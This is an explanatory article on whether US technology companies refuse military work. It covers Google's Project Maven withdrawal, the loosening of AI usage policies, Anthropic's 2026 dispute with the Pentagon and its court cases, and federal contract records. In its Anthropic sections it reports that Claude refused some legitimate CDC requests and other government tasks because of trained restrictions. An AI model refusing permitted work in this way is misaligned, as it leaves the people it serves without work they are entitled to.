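# The claim that Silicon Valley refuses to work with the military

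## How Google's 2018 withdrawal from Project Maven became a claim about a whole industry

People who claim that Silicon Valley refuses to work with the military mean that American commercial technology companies, including Amazon and Microsoft near Seattle, will not supply the US armed forces, or will not supply them with their best work. Officials, executives and journalists have repeated the claim since 2018, when Google decided not to renew its part in Project Maven. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) had begun that program a year earlier to apply machine learning to drone footage. There is no single answer to whether the claim is true, because it combines what companies' rules allow, what companies sell and what their engineers are willing to build, and a company can be strict on one of these and accommodating on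 the others.

The claim would have sounded odd for most of Silicon Valley's history. *Cold War Armory* (2002), a study of military contracting there, traces how Pentagon demand launched and sustained local makers of microwave electronics, missiles, satellites and semiconductors. Those contractors struggled when defense markets shrank in the late 1980s, but by then military research money had laid some of the groundwork for the start-ups of the 1990s.

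### The Maven contract and the protest

The Pentagon set up Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Conger and Cameron reported in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that the software's first task was to detect and label vehicles and other objects in up to 38 categories. It also let the Pentagon track individuals as they moved to and from different places. People familiar with the program told the Center for Public Integrity that the algorithms tagged objects for analysts and did not select targets or order strikes.

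Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 on an 18-month contract, as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company. According to The Intercept, Google used that arrangement to conceal its role. Executives later told staff the work was worth only $9 million, though they expected it to grow to $250 million a year. At a kickoff meeting in October 2017, Patrick Shanahan, then deputy defense secretary, asked for "a built-in AI capability" in all future systems deployed in the field, according to an internal email described in Reuters' *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018).

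Most Google employees learned of the contract in late February 2018, and the public in March. A spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that Google was supplying open-source software for use on unclassified data, and that the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured staff that it would not fly drones or launch weapons. Employees answered in an open letter, *We work for Google* (2018), that this didn't matter because the military could easily put the software to those uses once it had it. They asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and publish a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". They also rejected the excuse that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part in such work too, so the best-known document of the revolt presents Google's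 rivals as willing military suppliers.

The letter had over 3,000 signatures when it became public in April and nearly 4,000 by mid-May. Kowitt (2019), *Inside Google's Civil War*, gives a final count of nearly 5,000. Google and its parent company Alphabet had more than 100,000 employees by 2019, so roughly one in twenty signed.

Press accounts disagree on how many people resigned. Gizmodo (2018) broke the story in May after talking to several of those leaving, and reported about a dozen resignations. By the start of June, Reuters reported "at least 13", citing a person familiar with the deal. A few days later, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) gave the number as "dozens" without a source. About thirteen is the better-supported figure for the spring of 2018, though others may have left afterwards. Some of those who resigned wanted Google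 out of military work altogether, some objected to handing this particular task to algorithms, and several were angry at how little executives had told them.

There seems to have been no walkout over Maven, though some accounts mention one. A CNET report, *Project Maven*, described the people resigning in May as "walking out", and Silicon Republic's *Google staff resign in protest of continuing military collaboration* (2018) used the subheading "Staff walk out" for the same dozen resignations. The famous Google walkout came on 1 November 2018, when 20,000 employees in 50 cities protested against the company's handling of sexual harassment. Meredith Whittaker, one of its organizers, had also campaigned against Maven, which probably made it easier for later writers to confuse the two.

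On 1 June 2018 Greene told the cloud staff that Google would work on Maven until the contract ran out in March 2019 and would not renew it. Most of the activists took this as a victory. Pichai played down their part in it, saying later that year, "We don't run the company by referendum," and that he had listened to the people who actually build AI. The two accounts overlap, because several senior engineers had been raising objections internally before most of the company knew the contract existed.

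### What Google gave up and what it kept

A week after Greene's announcement Google published a set of AI principles, which included four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause "overall harm", unless the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks";
- weapons, and any technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
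- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- anything whose purpose "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Directly below the list Pichai wrote that "we will continue our work with governments and the military in many other areas", and named cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. In a companion post Google's cloud division apologized for nothing, promised to honor the existing Maven contract and offered the military "other forms of cloud initiatives". (Google removed the pledge on weapons in February 2025, as Nolan recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).)

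This rule is much narrower than what the letter's signers had asked for, and it is hard to apply. Software that labels trucks in drone video does not obviously have injury as its principal purpose. Yet according to the NZ Herald, the company said it would not have bid for Maven had the principles existed at the time, so it evidently considered more than the rule's wording.

Even Google's exit from Maven was partial. In 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff by email that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computing service. The Intercept, which obtained the email, saw the arrangement as a hedge. Walker presented it as consistent with Google's AI principles because the company would be renting out computing power, not supplying AI. He also said Google's ethics reviewers had approved the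 new vendor.

Google's second withdrawal of 2018 helped make the first look like part of a pattern. In October, Google dropped out of the bidding for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a planned ten-year contract, worth up to $10 billion, to move Pentagon data to a commercial cloud. In a statement quoted by Packt Hub, Google said it "couldn't be assured" that the work would fit its AI principles. It probably had a commercial reason as well. Conger and Cameron had pointed out in March that Amazon and Microsoft sold cloud services built to hold secret data and Google did not, which would have put Google at a disadvantage in bidding to host the Pentagon's files.

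Microsoft's managers faced the same objection from employees but stayed in the bidding. In an open letter, writers who signed as Microsoft employees protested that many of them did not believe "what we build should be used for waging war". Amazon, IBM and Oracle, the other bidders that Bloomberg listed in *Amazon Will 'Continue to Support' Defense Department, Jeff Bezos Says*, also stayed in. Of the five large companies, only Google withdrew, and Microsoft won the contract in October 2019.

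### From one company to an industry

Inside the Pentagon, officials first treated the loss of Google as a failure of persuasion. An internal memo of 28 June 2018, which went to about fifty defense officials, read: "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative." Its writer feared losing the "hearts and minds" of the experts whose help the military needed for AI, according to a later account by the Center for Public Integrity. The memo dealt with reputation. The broader charge that Silicon Valley refuses to work with the military took shape in public over the following year, and most of the people who made it had something to sell.

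Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and its chief executive at the time, spoke at a *Wired* magazine event on 15 October 2018, a week after Google had left the JEDI bidding. "If big tech companies are going to turn their back" on the Pentagon, he said, "this country is going to be in trouble". *Amazon's Bezos*, a BBC report, quoted the remark. The warning was conditional, and Bezos added that Amazon, the favorite for JEDI, would go on supporting the Pentagon. He used nearly the same line in December 2019, when Amazon was contesting the award to Microsoft. Defense One's *Amazon's Bezos Hits Silicon Valley For Not Working With Pentagon* (2019) shows how such a remark can be exaggerated when it is repeated. Its headline describes an industry that does not work with the Pentagon, although the article is about two of the industry's largest companies fighting over a Pentagon contract.

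At a security forum in Halifax in November 2018, General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior military officer, said that he had "a hard time with companies that are working very hard" to get into the Chinese market and "then don't want to work with the U.S. military". He had no contract to win, but he spoke for the military, which wanted its supplier back. He did not name Google, but most listeners probably knew he meant it, because the company was opening an AI center in Beijing and had been working on a censored search engine for China. The Breaking Defense reporter wrote of "some tech giants", but the headline, *Pentagon Frustrated By Silicon Valley Rejection* (2018), attributed the rejection to Silicon Valley as a whole. Speaking to *The Washington Post* that December, Dunford called the compromises companies made for the sake of business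 in China "inexplicable", as Garamone (2018) reported in *Dunford Discusses Near-Peer Competition, Keeping U.S. Military Edge*.

On 14 March 2019, Josh Hawley asked in the Senate whether Google was refusing to work with the Pentagon. Patrick Shanahan, by then acting secretary of defense, corrected him. "I haven't heard the word refuse," he said, "but there's a lack of willingness to support DOD programs." According to the transcript released by Senator Hawley's office (2019), Hawley then moved on, with Dunford's help, to the benefit that China's military drew from Google's work in China. Commentators took up that point. A few weeks later, an opinion piece in The Japan Times (2019) agreed with Dunford's criticism of Google and discussed the company's work in China alongside its exit from Maven.

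The investor Peter Thiel made the most extreme accusation. In a July 2019 speech, he asked whether Chinese intelligence had infiltrated Google, and whether this explained its "seemingly treasonous decision to work with the Chinese military" and not with the American one (quoted in Gruber 2019). Dunford had argued that commercial work in China ends up benefiting the Chinese military, whereas Thiel said Google had chosen to work with it. Thiel was a co-founder and the largest shareholder of Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to the US military and competes for the kind of work Google had given up.

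Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, made the argument most often. In January 2019 he told CNBC that tech companies' opposition to defense contracts was "borderline craven" and "a loser position" (*Palantir CEO rips his Silicon Valley peers*, 2019). That September he wrote in *The Washington Post*, "The U.S. Marine serves; the Silicon Valley executives walk." By early 2020 Business Insider had reported that Palantir was itself working on Maven. Karp didn't confirm the report, but said in an interview, "If this were true, I'd be very proud" (quoted in Feuer, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp defends his company's relationship with government agencies*, 2020). By August 2020 Palantir was using the contrast in its pitch to investors. In a letter included in its filing to go public, Karp wrote that the company shared "fewer and fewer of the technology sector's values" (Los Angeles Times, *Palantir files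 for IPO with manifesto against Silicon Valley surveillance*, 2020). In April 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a manifesto in which he was still urging American technology companies to build AI weapons and ignore protesters.

Having a stake in the outcome doesn't make any of these people wrong. It is more telling that Karp's own article acknowledges that many of the big internet companies have lucrative government contracts. He objected that they accept some contracts and abandon others under pressure from staff and activists. That is a serious objection about who should decide how a democracy uses its technology, but it applies only to companies that already do business with the government.

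Some journalists doubted from the start that Silicon Valley had broken with the military. Mathew Ingram, in CJR's *The ties between Silicon Valley and the military run deep* (2018), called Maven "only the tip of a rather large iceberg" the day after Google published its principles. He noted that defense-related grants had supported the early research for Google's search engine, that two Google figures sat on a Pentagon advisory board, and that Microsoft often boasted about its military work. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had all competed for the Maven contract, according to PBS News Hour. In October, GZERO Media's *TECH IN THE TRENCHES* described individual companies "making different calculations", which fits the JEDI bidding much better than the claim that Silicon Valley as a whole refused military work.

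### The argument in its parts

Few of these speakers set out their reasoning in full. Put together from what they said, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Technology companies forbid military use of their products.
2. They do little business with the armed forces.
3. Their engineers will not do the work.
4. Therefore the military is denied the best technology.

Google's principles, two withdrawals and employee petition in 2018 lent some support to each premise, but none of the premises follows from the others. A company can publish strict rules and still have a large military business, and engineers can sign a protest letter and still deliver the code.

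The conclusion also rests on an unstated assumption that nobody else of equal ability will step in. More than a dozen large defense firms offered to take over Maven after Google's announcement, but Pentagon officials doubted their quality. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, told the Center for Public Integrity that without the industry's best minds "we're going to pay somebody who is far less capable" to build a worse product, and that its mistakes might put soldiers in danger. His worry would come true only if the other leading technology companies followed Google's example.

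## What companies' rules forbid, and whether a condition is a refusal

The first premise, that technology companies forbid military use of their products, is ambiguous because people use "refuse" for three different decisions. A company may turn away every military customer. It may sell to the armed forces but prohibit certain uses, as Google's 2018 principles did with weapons. Or it may pass up a single contract, as Google did with JEDI, and bid for the next one. Read literally, the premise is true only if companies ban all military customers. Two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Meta, had such a ban in writing, and both lifted it for the US military in 2024.

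### How the written rules changed

Until January 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, listed "military and warfare" and "weapons development" among the forbidden uses in its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its products. It then rewrote the policy, dropping "military and warfare" and telling customers not to use the service to harm themselves or others, with "develop or use weapons" as an example. OpenAI said it wanted rules people could easily remember and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That project had begun under the old policy, so OpenAI had not applied the ban to all military work.

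Meta's policy for Llama, a family of language models that anyone can download, prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications". In November 2024 Meta kept that wording but exempted US defense and security agencies, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. The ban still applied to most other users. Meta argued that America and other democracies would be better off if American open models beat Chinese ones. A few days earlier, news had broken that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older Llama model, so the ban was probably restraining American contractors more than anyone else. Meta's announcement referred to "responsible and ethical uses" and described one partner tuning Llama to help plan operations, but it listed no military use that the exempted customers had to avoid.

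Anthropic, which makes Claude, kept a strict general policy but wrote exceptions to it. In June 2024 it announced that selected government agencies could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, including for early warning of military activity. It said it was tailoring its rules to each agency's mission and legal powers. It kept its bans on designing or using weapons, on malicious cyber operations and on disinformation. That November it joined Palantir and Amazon's cloud division to offer Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies on systems cleared for secret data.

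Anthropic then loosened its terms again. By January 2026, its policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, as Judge Rita Lin recorded in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic never changed its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action.

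Google loosened its rules the most. In February 2025 it removed the pledge against weapons and surveillance, as Nolan recounts, along with the rest of its list of applications it would not pursue. In a post announcing the change, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". Under the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it doesn't rule out any category of military work.

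After that, none of these four companies had a general rule against serving the US military. Amazon and Microsoft had been competing for its contracts all along. Only limits on particular uses remained, and in 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove those too.

### Anthropic and the "any lawful use" clause

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a product for any legal purpose, even one the supplier's rules forbid. The Pentagon had been asking Anthropic for one since the previous autumn, when the two sides began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's in-house AI platform.

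Defense and intelligence agencies had already been using Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a dedicated version, Claude Gov. The Pentagon's security agency had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the usage limits in force throughout. In the negotiations Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but not the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

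Anthropic had different reasons for the two restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. That objection might no longer apply as models improve. He also argued that AI enables a kind of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. The company also opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), and a better model would not resolve that objection.

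Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which lets the Pentagon exclude its products from military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Lin later held it against the government that these threats contradicted each other by treating Anthropic as both dangerous and indispensable.

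Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks, sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

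### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's answer

Michael had set out the Pentagon's reasoning in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", that it had demanded an approval role in operational decisions, and that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. The last claim referred to a remark by an Anthropic executive to a contractor. Press reports in the court record linked the remark to Palantir and to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A commander who hears that a supplier is questioning how its software was used has reason to wonder whether the software will work next time.

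Anthropic replied that it could not do what Michael feared, because once a model is running on military systems, the company cannot see what users type, change the model or switch it off. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use its executive had asked about. The claim about an "approval role" came from a meeting in December 2025 where, by Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to go past one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any say in operations beyond those limits. Still, Anthropic had offered the call as a concession, and a military planner would refuse to depend on calling a vendor in the middle of a crisis.

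The harder problem is that a supplier shapes a model before delivering it. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, and that training comes with the product whatever the contract says. In 2025 Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The agency was using the commercial version, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The episode shows that trained refusals can obstruct legitimate government work, and that outside combat the supplier and customer can resolve them.

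### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, which define the danger differently. One, from 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to deny its function. Anthropic challenged the first designation in San Francisco and the second in Washington, because challenges under the 2018 statute go directly to the federal appeals court there, the D.C. Circuit.

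Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August 2026. The government had already conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found that the designation under the 2010 law was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against the company for criticizing it. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she wrote that the Pentagon is "free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so the military does not have to buy Claude.

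The appeals court ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. He pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. In his reading, a supplier can fall under the 2018 law without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". To the point about deployed models, he answered that the Pentagon will want new versions, each shaped by Anthropic's training, and that it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Bot Mutiny quotes both passages.

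Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant deceit and subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or face the same label.

The two courts disagreed more sharply over motive. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon kept trying to expand their relationship through 2024 and 2025 and acted only when the negotiations failed. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," he wrote in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). That finding helped the Pentagon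 in court, but it counts against the broader claim about Silicon Valley, because on the majority's own account Anthropic was a willing military supplier that turned down one term.

Since Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, both judgments stand for now, and the surviving designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

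### What the other companies signed

In 2026, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and then Google agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose on classified networks, the government computer systems used for military planning and intelligence work. Nolan reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar language.

"Lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies may already buy Americans' personal data from commercial brokers and have AI assemble it, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. On weapons, the main American restraint is a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon can rewrite it. A supplier that accepts the clause therefore relies on rules that its customer partly controls.

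Google's agreement does mention both of Anthropic's concerns. It says the technology "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States, or for weapons that operate autonomously without proper human supervision, and "is not intended for" either purpose. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that Google has to remove any safeguard in the model that blocks something lawful the government wants to do.

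OpenAI seems to have kept more restrictions. It had publicly backed Anthropic's two limits before signing, and Bullock thought its contract guaranteed that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. He also saw no requirement that OpenAI remove safeguards. But OpenAI has published only a small part of the contract, and Bullock cautioned that other clauses might undo the guarantee. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for the deal, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Less is known about xAI's terms beyond its acceptance of the clause.

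A dispute over one document shows how hard it is to check any of this from outside. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract file, released under freedom of information law, in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the file was an early draft, that it rejected the language and that the signed version omits it. But the records request had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that the file was the signed version before retracting that within hours. OpenAI's account may well be right, but either way the Pentagon wanted control over how models behave as well as over what contracts permit.

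It has since gained some of that control by other means. In June a presidential memo barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on without the government's prior approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The memo addresses the fear that a supplier might shut off a model already in use, but not refusals that a supplier trains into the next version.

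### Whether two conditions amount to a refusal

There is a serious argument that Anthropic refused to work with the military. An army needs tools that work on every lawful order, and it cannot stop to check a license. The two limits look narrow, but someone has to decide where they begin, such as whether a weapon is autonomous if software proposes a target and a tired officer approves it in two seconds. Whoever decides that shares in military command, and Anthropic is not elected. The clause was also the Pentagon's condition for every AI contract, and competitors signed it. A company that knows these are the only terms on offer and rejects them has chosen not to supply the military.

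Joel Thayer, a lawyer who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, drew a slightly different line in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He wrote that a company may "decline its business", but objected that this one "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". His objection is to a supplier that wants to work with the military and keep a say in how its technology is used. That is a different problem from an outright refusal, though it may be a worse one for a commander.

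The argument that a condition is not a refusal starts from what Anthropic was willing to do. It had permitted offensive cyber operations and intelligence analysis, and had built a version of Claude for national security users. It offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if the two could not agree. When it was excluded, it went to court to reverse the decision, which suggests it wanted to keep working with the armed forces. The weapons limit also made little difference to the Pentagon in the short run. A Google researcher told Nolan that current language models are too slow and too large to run on something like a drone.

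The government also acted as though a supplier could set some conditions and still be useful. It worked with Anthropic under the two limits for more than a year, and it may have accepted a partial limit on surveillance from OpenAI. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April 2026, weeks after the designation.

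The second argument describes the situation more accurately. Anthropic refused two uses and one contract clause, which is different from refusing to work with the military. But the first argument is right about the consequence. When a buyer insists on a single term, a supplier that rejects it is left out of the buyer's systems, just as if it had never bid.

In September, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the military's classified AI work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven, the program Google had left, had moved months earlier. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had led the case against Anthropic and was not a neutral judge. Another official told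 Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home, but blamed GenAI.mil's missing features rather than its models. Michael also conceded a mistake unrelated to the dispute. Before it began, he said, the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", which was Claude.

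## What technology companies sell to the military

The claim's second premise is that technology companies do little business with the armed forces. The US government publishes records of most of what it buys, and these contradict the premise for Microsoft and Amazon, which kept selling to the Pentagon after Google left Maven. The records come closer to supporting it for Apple, and for Google, Facebook and Twitter until about 2020. But the published sums measure different things, and the largest are often the least informative.

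### Ceilings, obligations and hidden suppliers

A contract ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract, and an obligation is money it has legally committed. Companies and newspapers tend to quote the ceiling, which can be far larger than the obligation. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's June 2025 agreement at a value of $200,000,000, with $1,999,998, or about one percent, obligated at signing.

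By the end of March 2026, nine months later, the Pentagon had extended the work by a year and raised its potential value by one dollar, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a procurement-data page titled with the agreement's number. Total obligations were still about $2 million. Google and Anthropic signed similar agreements in July 2025, each with an upper limit of $200 million and about $2 million obligated at the start, according to the U.S. Department of Defense notice for Google and the HigherGov record for Anthropic. The three contracts therefore began with a little under $6 million in obligations, against combined ceilings of $600 million. The companies may have earned more since, because public records can lag behind amendments and may leave out secret work.

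All three are "other transaction" agreements, which bypass the standard contracting rules and leave little public record. The Pentagon made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400, worth $18 billion, in 2024, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. In 2021 and 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department did not know how many of these agreements it had or what they were worth.

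Contract ceilings overstate a company's military business, but lists of direct contracts understate it because they omit work and sales that go through other companies. ECS Federal, not the government, paid Google for its work on Maven, so a search for contracts awarded to Google would have missed its best-known military work. The military also often buys cloud services and software through resellers.

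Venture capital investment in defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook figures cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. This is good evidence that Silicon Valley's investors want defense business, but it reflects what they expect the Pentagon to buy, and a start-up can be valued at billions of dollars while having very little revenue.

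### Sales in the years of the supposed refusal

Tech Inquiry, a small nonprofit of technology workers, tested the claim in *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Poulson, 2020), which analyzed public federal contract records from the start of 2016 to early July 2020. Poulson distrusted dollar totals, partly because government auditors had found that fewer than one percent of awards had fully consistent data, and instead ranked companies within each of 26 agencies. These ranged from the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency to the FBI and the Bureau of Prisons.

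Poulson ranked each company three ways at each agency, by money obligated, by the value of the options the agency had exercised, and by contract ceiling, and kept the best rank. For about ten companies, Poulson also searched contract descriptions for names and products such as "azure" or "govcloud", went through thousands of results by hand, and estimated how much of each payment had passed through a reseller to the company.

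That step made the most difference for Amazon, which had few direct contracts because intermediaries, including ECS Federal, handled almost all its government cloud sales. Poulson attributed 477 indirect contracts to Amazon, 384 to Google and 6,860 to Microsoft. The companies descended from the old Hewlett-Packard ranked in the top ten at eight of the 26 agencies, and IBM, Dell, Cisco, Oracle and Nvidia also had significant roles. Palantir, whose founders had done much to spread the claim, and Anduril, a young company that makes autonomous weapons systems, were modest contractors by comparison.

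Of the best-known technology companies, only Facebook, Apple and Twitter seemed to avoid major military and police contracts. Google did little direct business, though in May 2020 it won a secure cloud contract through the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley. Poulson concluded that accounts of a massive divide were "anecdotal and qualitatively false". Michael Brown, the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, had already called the coverage of Maven "overblown" in July 2019 and pointed to Amazon and Microsoft as companies that supported the government.

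Poulson's method favors the companies because it keeps the best of three ranks, so a contract with a high ceiling can be enough to rank a company highly. Microsoft came second at the Defense Information Systems Agency entirely because of the JEDI cloud contract, which had a $10 billion ceiling but a guaranteed minimum of only $1 million over two years. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2021. The counts also include a lot of ordinary software. Only 443 of Microsoft's 6,860 indirect contracts were for cloud services. Someone who believes that Silicon Valley holds back its best work could fairly reply that selling Windows licenses to the Navy proves very little. That objection is weaker for Amazon, which indirectly sold the military largely cloud computing, the same product it sells to its most demanding commercial customers.

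*How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (González 2024), a paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, used Tech Inquiry's data to reach a larger total of about $28 billion in awards to three companies from 2018 to 2022. The awards were $13.5 billion to Microsoft, $10.2 billion to Amazon and $4.3 billion to Google's parent, Alphabet. The paper's summary discusses defense and intelligence contracts but does not list the agencies behind the total, so the full $28 billion cannot be assumed to be Pentagon spending. It is also unclear how much the government paid. Alphabet's $4.3 billion is hard to reconcile with Google's low rankings in the 2020 analysis, unless Alphabet won large awards after mid-2020 or the total includes some contract ceilings.

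Even if only a fraction of the $28 billion was for military work, and only part of that was ever spent, Microsoft and Amazon were substantial suppliers. In those same years, officials and executives were saying that the industry refused to work with the military.

The claim is partly right in that technology companies receive a small share of military spending. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists looked at nine AI companies that had recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned large stakes in companies that did. Together they had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for defense work in the last fiscal year, or roughly 0.6 percent of a Pentagon budget of nearly $1 trillion. Five traditional contractors, led by Lockheed Martin, take about a third of what the department commits to contracts each year. Most of that money buys ships, aircraft and missiles, which Google and Microsoft do not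 make, so their small share is weak evidence that they refuse military work.

### What the AI developers agreed to build

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO 2025). OpenAI had signed a month earlier. The companies were to develop AI "agents" (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) for military, intelligence and office work.

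The companies' own announcements were mild. OpenAI wrote about improving health care for service members and their families, making purchasing data easier to examine, and supporting cyber defense. Anthropic described prototypes that would advance national security and said it had been working with federal agencies for more than a year. Kelly (2025) called the award a "$200 million-ceiling contract" in the text of *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, but the headline omitted the word "ceiling."

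The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, that were released through a lawsuit. The four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included logistics, intelligence, "warfighting" and automated decisions.

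The agreements also covered much more than software. The Pentagon could give the companies test data and briefings on its missions so they could adapt their models to military problems. In return, the companies would advise it on AI strategy, forecast the risks of future models and take part in simulated crises with its staff. Google was to brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI. All four contracts included plans to refine models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

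OpenAI went well beyond reluctant compliance in an amendment to its contract dated 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic ran out. Under the amendment, OpenAI would place its own engineers inside the military to help staff use its models, including at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the papers cast doubt on the limits these companies say they have set, because they had signed up to work on "autonomous systems" before announcing their limits on autonomous weapons. That may go too far, since an autonomous system can be a supply drone or a program that patches computers, and the redactions hide most of the descriptions that would show what the work involved. The papers also record what the companies promised, which may differ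 from what they delivered. But they are strong evidence that the companies were willing to work with the military, since all four accepted the word "warfighting" in a contract.

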